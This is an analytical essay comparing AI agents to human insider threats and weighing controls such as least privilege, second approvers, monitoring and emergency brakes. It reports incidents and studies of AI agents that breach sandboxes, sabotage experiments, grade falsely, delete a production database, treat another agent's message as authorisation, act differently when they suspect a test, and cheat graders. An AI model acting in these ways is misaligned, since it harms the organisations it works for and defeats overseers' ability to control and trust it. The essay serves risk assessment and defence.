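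METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers, and Fable 5.1 was itself newer than Mythos 5. Yet the rate of sandbox breaches fell by a factor of more than 12 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. This is good evidence that greater capability need not bring more rule-breaking. Expected loss would fall by the same factor if nothing else changed, but it would stay about the same if the newer model's breaches did about 12 times as much damage.

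Newer models also suspect more often that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a trial in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves when it doesn't.

Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test affected an actual choice. It found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

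The effect could be large. If a model suspected a test in 90% of runs and never broke out of the sandbox in those runs, an overall breach rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 31% in the remaining runs, not far below Mythos 5's.

The little direct evidence points to smaller effects, and they don't always run in the same direction. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of blackmail in the 2025 scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in four of the eight in which it didn't. Most of the improvement in the sandbox results is probably real, but nobody can say how much of it would carry over to ordinary use.

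### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic used to describe the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as very low. It raised the rating to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The full argument is in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). One of the report's main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed.

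In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the low rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

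The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but didn't. The company had an interest in a favourable verdict, so the reviewers' criticisms carry particular weight.

Their reasoning challenges the expectation that greater capability will make AI agents safer. If the risk is low because models lack ability, each new model makes that less reassuring unless its behaviour or the safeguards improve at least as fast. Anthropic lists among the limits of its argument that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly with scale. The fall in sandbox breaches shows that behaviour can improve quickly, but it was measured in a test that models may increasingly recognise.

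### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Some researchers take the comparison with human insiders further than the evidence allows. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the comparison "precise". On this account, the most dangerous human insiders have sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of their organisation's goals, and a misaligned agent is like them. But most known saboteurs wanted revenge, and spies more often needed money. The trader Jérôme Kerviel, who said he was trying to make money for his bank, fits the description better than the spy Robert Hanssen.

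The survey also defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that behaves correctly in every evaluation, and concludes that no test before release can detect it. This conclusion follows from the definition, not from evidence about AI systems. Tests have caught several models sabotaging work, giving false grades and leaving their sandboxes.

An AI agent has no career or wages, so several of the stresses that precede human attacks, such as missing a bonus, falling into debt or losing a pension, don't apply. Dismissal and prison don't deter it either, except to the extent that its training has made it respond to the prospect of replacement. A goal, a preference about how developers will train other models, or an unfinished task can take the place of a motive. None of these produces the debts or quarrels with colleagues that investigators look for in people.

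A second difference between AI agents and employees is that copies of a model are identical. An employer can remove the danger by dismissing a saboteur, but not by replacing one copy of a model with another. However, researchers can test a model in the same situation as often as they like, which they can't do with an employee. After about 670 runs without a betrayal, they could conclude with 95% confidence that an agent betrays its user in fewer than 0.45% of such runs. This advantage depends on the agent behaving the same way in tests as it does at work, and it shrinks as models get better at recognising tests.

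The third difference is that developers can change an agent's behaviour directly. They have made agents 12 times less likely to break a rule within a few months, which no training course has ever done for a workforce. But training can also make behaviour worse, as it did when OpenAI rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. An agent's good record is also evidence only about the version that earned it. An employee with ten years' service remains the same person, but a company that updates its AI agent may give all the old version's access to a new one that has never worked there.

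The parts of the human pattern that carry over best to AI are those about the organisation. Managers can fall into the trust trap with a program as easily as with a person, and an AI agent could use a password the organisation has forgotten it has, even without a grievance.

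## What follows for constraining capable agents

People who think carelessness is the greater risk tend to recommend training, clearer tools and good backups. Those who fear capable insiders would limit access and have a second person approve anything important. Those who worry most about rule-breaking would also give agents an acceptable way to abandon a task. All of these measures take time or money, so it helps to know which are worth having no matter which view is right.

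### Matching measures to failures

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the July attack mainly as a security problem, because agents had broken into a platform, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The two problems need different remedies. Fixing a software flaw stops agents from using it again, but agents still willing to cross limits may find another.

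Mistakes are the easiest failures to guard against, because a careless agent isn't trying to get around the safeguards. An employee who means to delete 40 records will stop if the confirmation prompt shows 40,000. A saboteur will click "yes", and someone who knows the deletion is against the rules but needs it to finish a job may do the same.

| Measure | Mistakes | Deliberate harm | Rule-breaking to finish a task |
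|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Reduces them | Does little | Helps if it covers tasks with no permitted solution |
| Asking the agent to confirm | Catches slips | Does nothing | Does little |
| Backups the agent can't change | Restores lost data | Restores lost data | Restores lost data |
| Narrow access | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss, unless the agent finds other access |
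| A second approver | Catches some | Stops an agent acting alone | Stops an agent acting alone |
| Independent review of records | Finds repeated errors | Can expose what an agent hid | Can expose shortcuts behind good results |
| A permitted way to stop | Helps when an agent is unsure | Does nothing | Removes much of the temptation |

Backups, narrow access, a second approver and independent review help against all three kinds of failure, so an organisation can adopt them without first deciding which view is right. Backups can restore deleted data, though they can't make a leaked secret private again.

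Security specialists use the term "least privilege" for giving an agent only the access its current task needs. A later study in the programme that Keeney and colleagues began describes a telecoms firm that didn't do this. When a payroll employee moved to a job that didn't require privileged access to payroll accounts, the firm left her access unchanged. An associate told her he was starting a financial services business and needed contact information. She gave him confidential data on 1,500 employees, which he used to commit more than 100 identity thefts, causing over $1 million in damage. Whether she was naive or complicit, she could not have given him the data if the firm had removed her old access.

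The same study describes a man who sabotaged a telecoms company so that he could come to its rescue and impress his new supervisor. He used a contractor's badge to enter the operations centre, where the computers were logged in with administrator access. He shut down the system that supplied callers' addresses to the emergency services and stole 55 backup tapes from two sites. Most areas switched to regional systems, but some had no backup. A manager watching for resentful employees would probably have missed him, but the regional systems limited the harm whatever his motive.

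Cappelli, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, recommend 16 practices, including least privilege, secure backups, extra caution with system administrators and closing people's accounts when they leave. They examined real attacks and asked what could have prevented each one or exposed it sooner. This is a good way to find missing precautions, but it can't show how often those precautions work, because prevented attacks leave no cases to study.

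### Why trust should not simply rise with competence

Organisations often reward good work with wider access and lighter supervision. But good work is strong evidence of skill and only weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it could gain by misbehaving. A standard rule of probability shows why:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this record from a bad agent ÷ chance of this record from a good one)

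Suppose one agent in 100 would misuse wide access if it had something to gain. An agent completes 500 tasks without a fault, but none of the tasks offered such a gain. Good and bad agents would have produced the same record, so the chance that this one is bad is still 1%. The record is strong evidence of skill, though, because it makes a failure rate above 0.6% on such tasks unlikely.

Now suppose ten of the tasks did offer a real opportunity to misbehave, and that a bad agent takes each opportunity 20% of the time. Only about 11% of bad agents would pass up all ten (0.8^10), so the chance that this agent is bad falls to about 0.1%. Those ten tasks provide more evidence about its conduct than the other 490. Testers can create such opportunities for an AI agent, but the result is much weaker evidence if the agent behaves well because it recognises the test.

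Background checks on people have a similar weakness. In ACFE's 2026 study, 88% of fraudsters had no previous charge or conviction for fraud. Employers had run background checks on 64% of them before hiring, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. In the other 12%, the employer saw a warning sign and hired the person anyway, so turning away everyone with a warning sign would have kept out only about 8% of all the fraudsters.

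This understates the value of screening, because applicants whom employers rejected after a bad check couldn't go on to defraud them. But a clean record is weak evidence of honesty, since most fraudsters have one too. If 99% of honest employees have no charge or conviction for fraud, compared with 88% of fraudsters, a clean record lowers the odds that someone is a fraudster by only about 11%. If the other 1% of honest employees have a charge or conviction, compared with 10% of fraudsters, finding one makes the odds ten times higher. So employers have good reason to be cautious about people with a bad record and to keep checking those with a clean one.

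Competence justifies removing some checks. An experienced accountant doesn't need a colleague to add up her columns again, because that check exists to catch mistakes and she rarely makes them. But she should still need someone else's approval to add a new supplier and pay it, because that approval guards against misconduct, which her accuracy doesn't make less likely.

### Evidence on controls against fraud

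ACFE compared the median fraud loss at organisations with and without each of 18 controls. The table shows eight of these controls.

| Control | Median loss without it | Median loss with it | Difference | Victims that had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $186,000 | $84,000 | 55% | 71% |
| Proactive data monitoring | $150,000 | $70,000 | 53% | 49% |
| Surprise audits | $149,000 | $74,000 | 50% | 44% |
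| Code of conduct | $200,000 | $100,000 | 50% | 88% |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $128,000 | $65,000 | 49% | 27% |
| Hotline | $150,000 | $100,000 | 33% | 73% |
| Dedicated fraud team | $125,000 | $100,000 | 20% | 54% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $108,000 | $100,000 | 7% | 14% |

All 18 controls were associated with lower losses. Frauds also ended sooner at organisations with the strongest controls. The median fraud lasted 8 months at organisations with surprise audits and 16 months at those without. This suggests that audits could reduce losses by ending frauds sooner, since a thief with less time usually takes less.

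But nobody assigned these controls at random, and well-run organisations probably have more of them, so the controls may look more effective than they are. A written code of conduct, for example, seems to do as much good as surprise audits, even though a dishonest employee can ignore it. That is probably because organisations without a code are badly run in other ways.

Organisation size can explain only part of the pattern. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss ($126,000), and only 17% of them monitored their data, compared with 58% of larger ones. However, the lowest median for any size group was $100,000. If only size mattered, the median loss at organisations with monitoring could be at most 21% lower, well short of the observed 53%.

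The fraudster's rank could matter more than surprise audits, because owners and executives cause much larger losses than employees. An owner who plans to falsify the accounts has a good reason not to introduce surprise audits. Some of the large losses at organisations without them may therefore be due to the fraudster's rank.

The comparison could also make a good control look useless. Suppose a company would have suffered five frauds, of $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $200,000 and $500,000, with a median of $40,000. If audits deter the three smallest, the company saves $90,000, but the median loss rises to $350,000. ACFE studied only frauds that happened, so its figures can't show how many a control prevented. The percentages also can't be added, because many organisations had several of the controls.

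The Ponemon Institute estimates that organisations save an average of $6.1 million by controlling and recording who uses administrator accounts (privileged access management), and $5.1 million by using software that looks for unusual user behaviour. The first saving equals about 31% of the average organisation's yearly insider costs, which include losses to credential thieves. The institute's summary gives no method for the estimates. If they come from comparing organisations with and without the tools, they have the same weakness as ACFE's figures. DTEX, the study's sponsor, also stands to gain from high estimates.

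These figures support using surprise audits, monitoring and limits on privileged access, all of which could plausibly reduce losses. They don't show that an organisation that adopts one of these controls will halve its losses.

### A $20 million fraud without a second check

Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive action so that no agent can complete it alone. A company that processed health insurance claims lost nearly $20 million without this safeguard. According to Keeney and her colleagues' research programme, one employee entered claims that nobody else had to check. He helped people involved in organised crime construct and submit false claims that the company would approve, and the money went to him and his accomplices.

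The criminals valued his position more than any rare skill. A second person required to check each claim against medical records might have noticed the false ones. The check would also have caught some honest errors, although someone with hundreds of claims to approve in a morning might not have read them.

A second approver can also join the fraud. Two or more people took part in 49% of the frauds in ACFE's study, and about half the accomplices were fellow employees. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. Groups may steal more because they can get past controls together, or because large schemes need more people. Cappelli and colleagues found that outsiders had recruited half the insiders who stole or altered information for financial gain, so an insider may have help even when nobody else inside is dishonest.

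Some insiders override the controls. In 19% of ACFE's cases, the examiner named this as the main weakness behind the fraud, and the proportion was about the same among employees, managers and executives. Requiring two signatures achieves little if a senior manager can tell a junior one to sign without reading.

The second approver of an AI agent's action needs to be independent of that agent. Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and in the Hugging Face attack an agent treated another agent's message as authorisation to continue. A model from a different developer helps somewhat, but a person should approve the few actions that could ruin the organisation.

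### When extra guards make things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Each new guard might be an insider who helps a thief. Guards may also pay less attention if they assume someone else is watching, and managers who feel safer may take bigger risks.

Extra guards reduce the risk of an inside theft only if they have to act together to open the vault. Suppose each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. With one guard, there is a 1% chance that someone who can open the vault is willing to rob it. With ten guards who can each open it alone, that chance rises to about 10%. If two guards must act together, a theft needs at least two disloyal guards among the ten, and the chance of that is about 0.4%.

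An AI monitoring program with wide access to an organisation's systems is also an insider. It needs to read other agents' records but rarely needs permission to change them.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Sagan draw on past cases to warn organisations against assuming that background checks will solve the problem, that colleagues will report warning signs, that staff follow the security rules or that insiders never conspire. In one of these cases, two Sikh bodyguards murdered the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in October 1984, a few months after the army had attacked the Golden Temple, the holiest site in Sikhism. Officials had wanted to keep Sikh guards away from her, but she refused.

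Excluding every Sikh guard would have been unfair to the loyal ones and would have done nothing about a disloyal guard of another faith. The case supports precautions that apply to everyone, such as reassessing people after a major event. Bunn and Sagan chose notable failures, however, so their guide shows what can go wrong but not how often.

### Support for employees

Sanctions can deepen a grievance, so relying on them alone may create some of the danger they are meant to prevent. Andrew Moore and other researchers at CERT argued in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016) that employers should balance restrictions with measures that give people less reason to do harm. They focused on how engaged employees are in their work, how connected they feel to colleagues and how much they believe the organisation values and supports them.

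In a small survey of organisations, those whose employees seemed to feel better supported reported less misconduct by insiders. It is unclear which caused which, because an employer that has just suffered an attack may become stricter and leave everyone feeling less supported. But the measures that help employees feel supported are mostly things a good employer would do anyway, such as handling complaints fairly. The database expert described by Keeney and her colleagues might never have attacked if human resources had dealt with her complaints.

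Support may also help an organisation discover problems. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, almost three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Rewards for whistleblowers were associated with losses only 7% lower, so money may not be the main reason people speak up. Someone who trusts her employer to protect her is probably more likely to report her manager.

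Little of this applies directly to an AI agent, which has no career to protect. The closest equivalent is to treat honest failure as acceptable during training.

### A permitted way to stop

Persistence on tasks that seemed impossible helped cause the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI now wants agents to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken, corrupted or impossible. It is expanding its use of graders, the programs that score an agent's work in training, to assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task or for stopping when it should. Microsoft has drafted a similar rule that a model must fail a task rather than work around its constraints.

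Such rewards are hard to set. Suppose an agent learns whichever behaviour earns the highest average score. It gets 1 point for solving a task honestly or cheating undetected, loses 0.5 points if the grader catches it cheating, and gets nothing for an honest attempt that fails.

| | Grader catches 70% of cheating | Grader catches 20% of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from cheating | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70 |
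| Average score from trying a hard task with a 60% chance of success | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reward for stopping that beats cheating | Anything above −0.05 | Anything above 0.70 |

If the grader catches 70% of cheating, a small reward for stopping, such as 0.1 points, is enough to beat cheating. The agent will still try the hard task, because trying earns 0.6 on average. If the grader catches only 20%, the reward for stopping has to be above 0.7. The agent would then earn more by giving up on the hard task than by trying it, so it would be honest but not very useful.

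Giving agents a permitted way to stop therefore works best alongside review that catches most cheating. Likewise, in an office, telling staff they may miss a deadline changes little if the person who quietly broke the rules to meet it gets promoted.

### OpenAI's other changes since July 2026

OpenAI has also strengthened the isolation of its test environments and now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in more of its training and testing. It is training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original permissions when they find exposed credentials. Its new incident rules make clearer who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test or approve restarting it, which was unclear before the July attack.

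Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. A pause within an hour would have been soon enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, which lasted for days, but far too late for PocketOS, whose database an agent deleted in nine seconds. Fast, irreversible actions therefore need to be limited or approved beforehand.

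Monitoring a model's written reasoning has a weakness too, because the text doesn't always show what caused the model's behaviour. OpenAI told reporters that it had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools. The July attack had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls the company's approach "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that a single failure need not become a disaster.

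OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors depend on OpenAI for access, so they are less independent than a regulator with a legal right to enter.

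OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such rigour is hard to achieve for AI models, whose behaviour can change as they become more capable.

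OpenAI is the main source for most of these changes, and nobody has yet published an independent estimate of how much they reduce the risk.

### Treating models as insider risks

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat all advanced models as insider risks. Constantin (2026) explains in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella's concern was that any capable agent with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, not that the models are malicious. Companies already verify powerful employees' identities, limit their privileges and record what they do, and he wants them to do the same with models.

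Nadella's main principle is to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The company using a model should decide what the model can access and do, and enforce those limits outside the model. No model should check its own work or be the only thing an important outcome depends on. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, and companies should promptly tell the people affected when a system fails.

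The proposal fits the evidence on human insiders well, because it doesn't require anyone to predict which agent will misbehave. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) highlights Nadella's advice that companies should not simply rely on assurances from AI developers. That is sensible, since a developer has an interest in describing its models as safe and can't know how each customer has set up its accounts.

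Microsoft has an interest too. ProMarket argued that Nadella's warnings about AI models in an earlier essay steer money towards cloud infrastructure, which Microsoft sells. Controls outside the model are also partly a product for cloud companies. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but a company following it should scrutinise its cloud provider's staff and software as closely as the model.

His proposal also focuses more on containing models than on making them behave better, but both are necessary. Limits on access would have stopped the PocketOS agent only if somebody had remembered every old token. Training the agent to be less willing to use a stray token would have helped even if someone had forgotten one.

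### The cost in speed and usefulness

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the company reviewed other paused research case by case before letting it resume.

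Forlini reports that the new safeguards add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that customers will wait longer for new agents, although OpenAI has said it won't pass monitoring costs directly on to them. But incidents also cost money. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing just to investigate the attack.

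When an ordinary company constrains its AI agents, the main drawbacks are staff time and delay. If a person has to approve everything an agent does, the company may gain little from having the agent. It can avoid most of the extra work and delay by requiring approval only for actions that are both serious and hard to reverse.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a year, of which 200 are irreversible. One action in 1,000 is a mistake, which costs $200,000 if the action is irreversible and $200 otherwise. A reviewer paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on each action and catches 80% of the mistakes.

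| Actions reviewed | Cost of review | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 200 irreversible | $1,000 | $32,000 |
| 9,800 reversible | $49,000 | $1,568 |

Reviewing the irreversible actions prevents losses worth 32 times its cost, while reviewing the reversible ones costs about 31 times what it saves. A reviewer with 200 decisions a year is also more likely to read each one properly than a reviewer with 10,000. Backups and occasional surprise checks would be cheaper for the reversible actions.

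An agent shouldn't decide which of its actions count as irreversible. The agent at PocketOS assumed that the volume it was deleting belonged only to a test environment, so it would probably have classified the deletion as an action that nobody needed to check.
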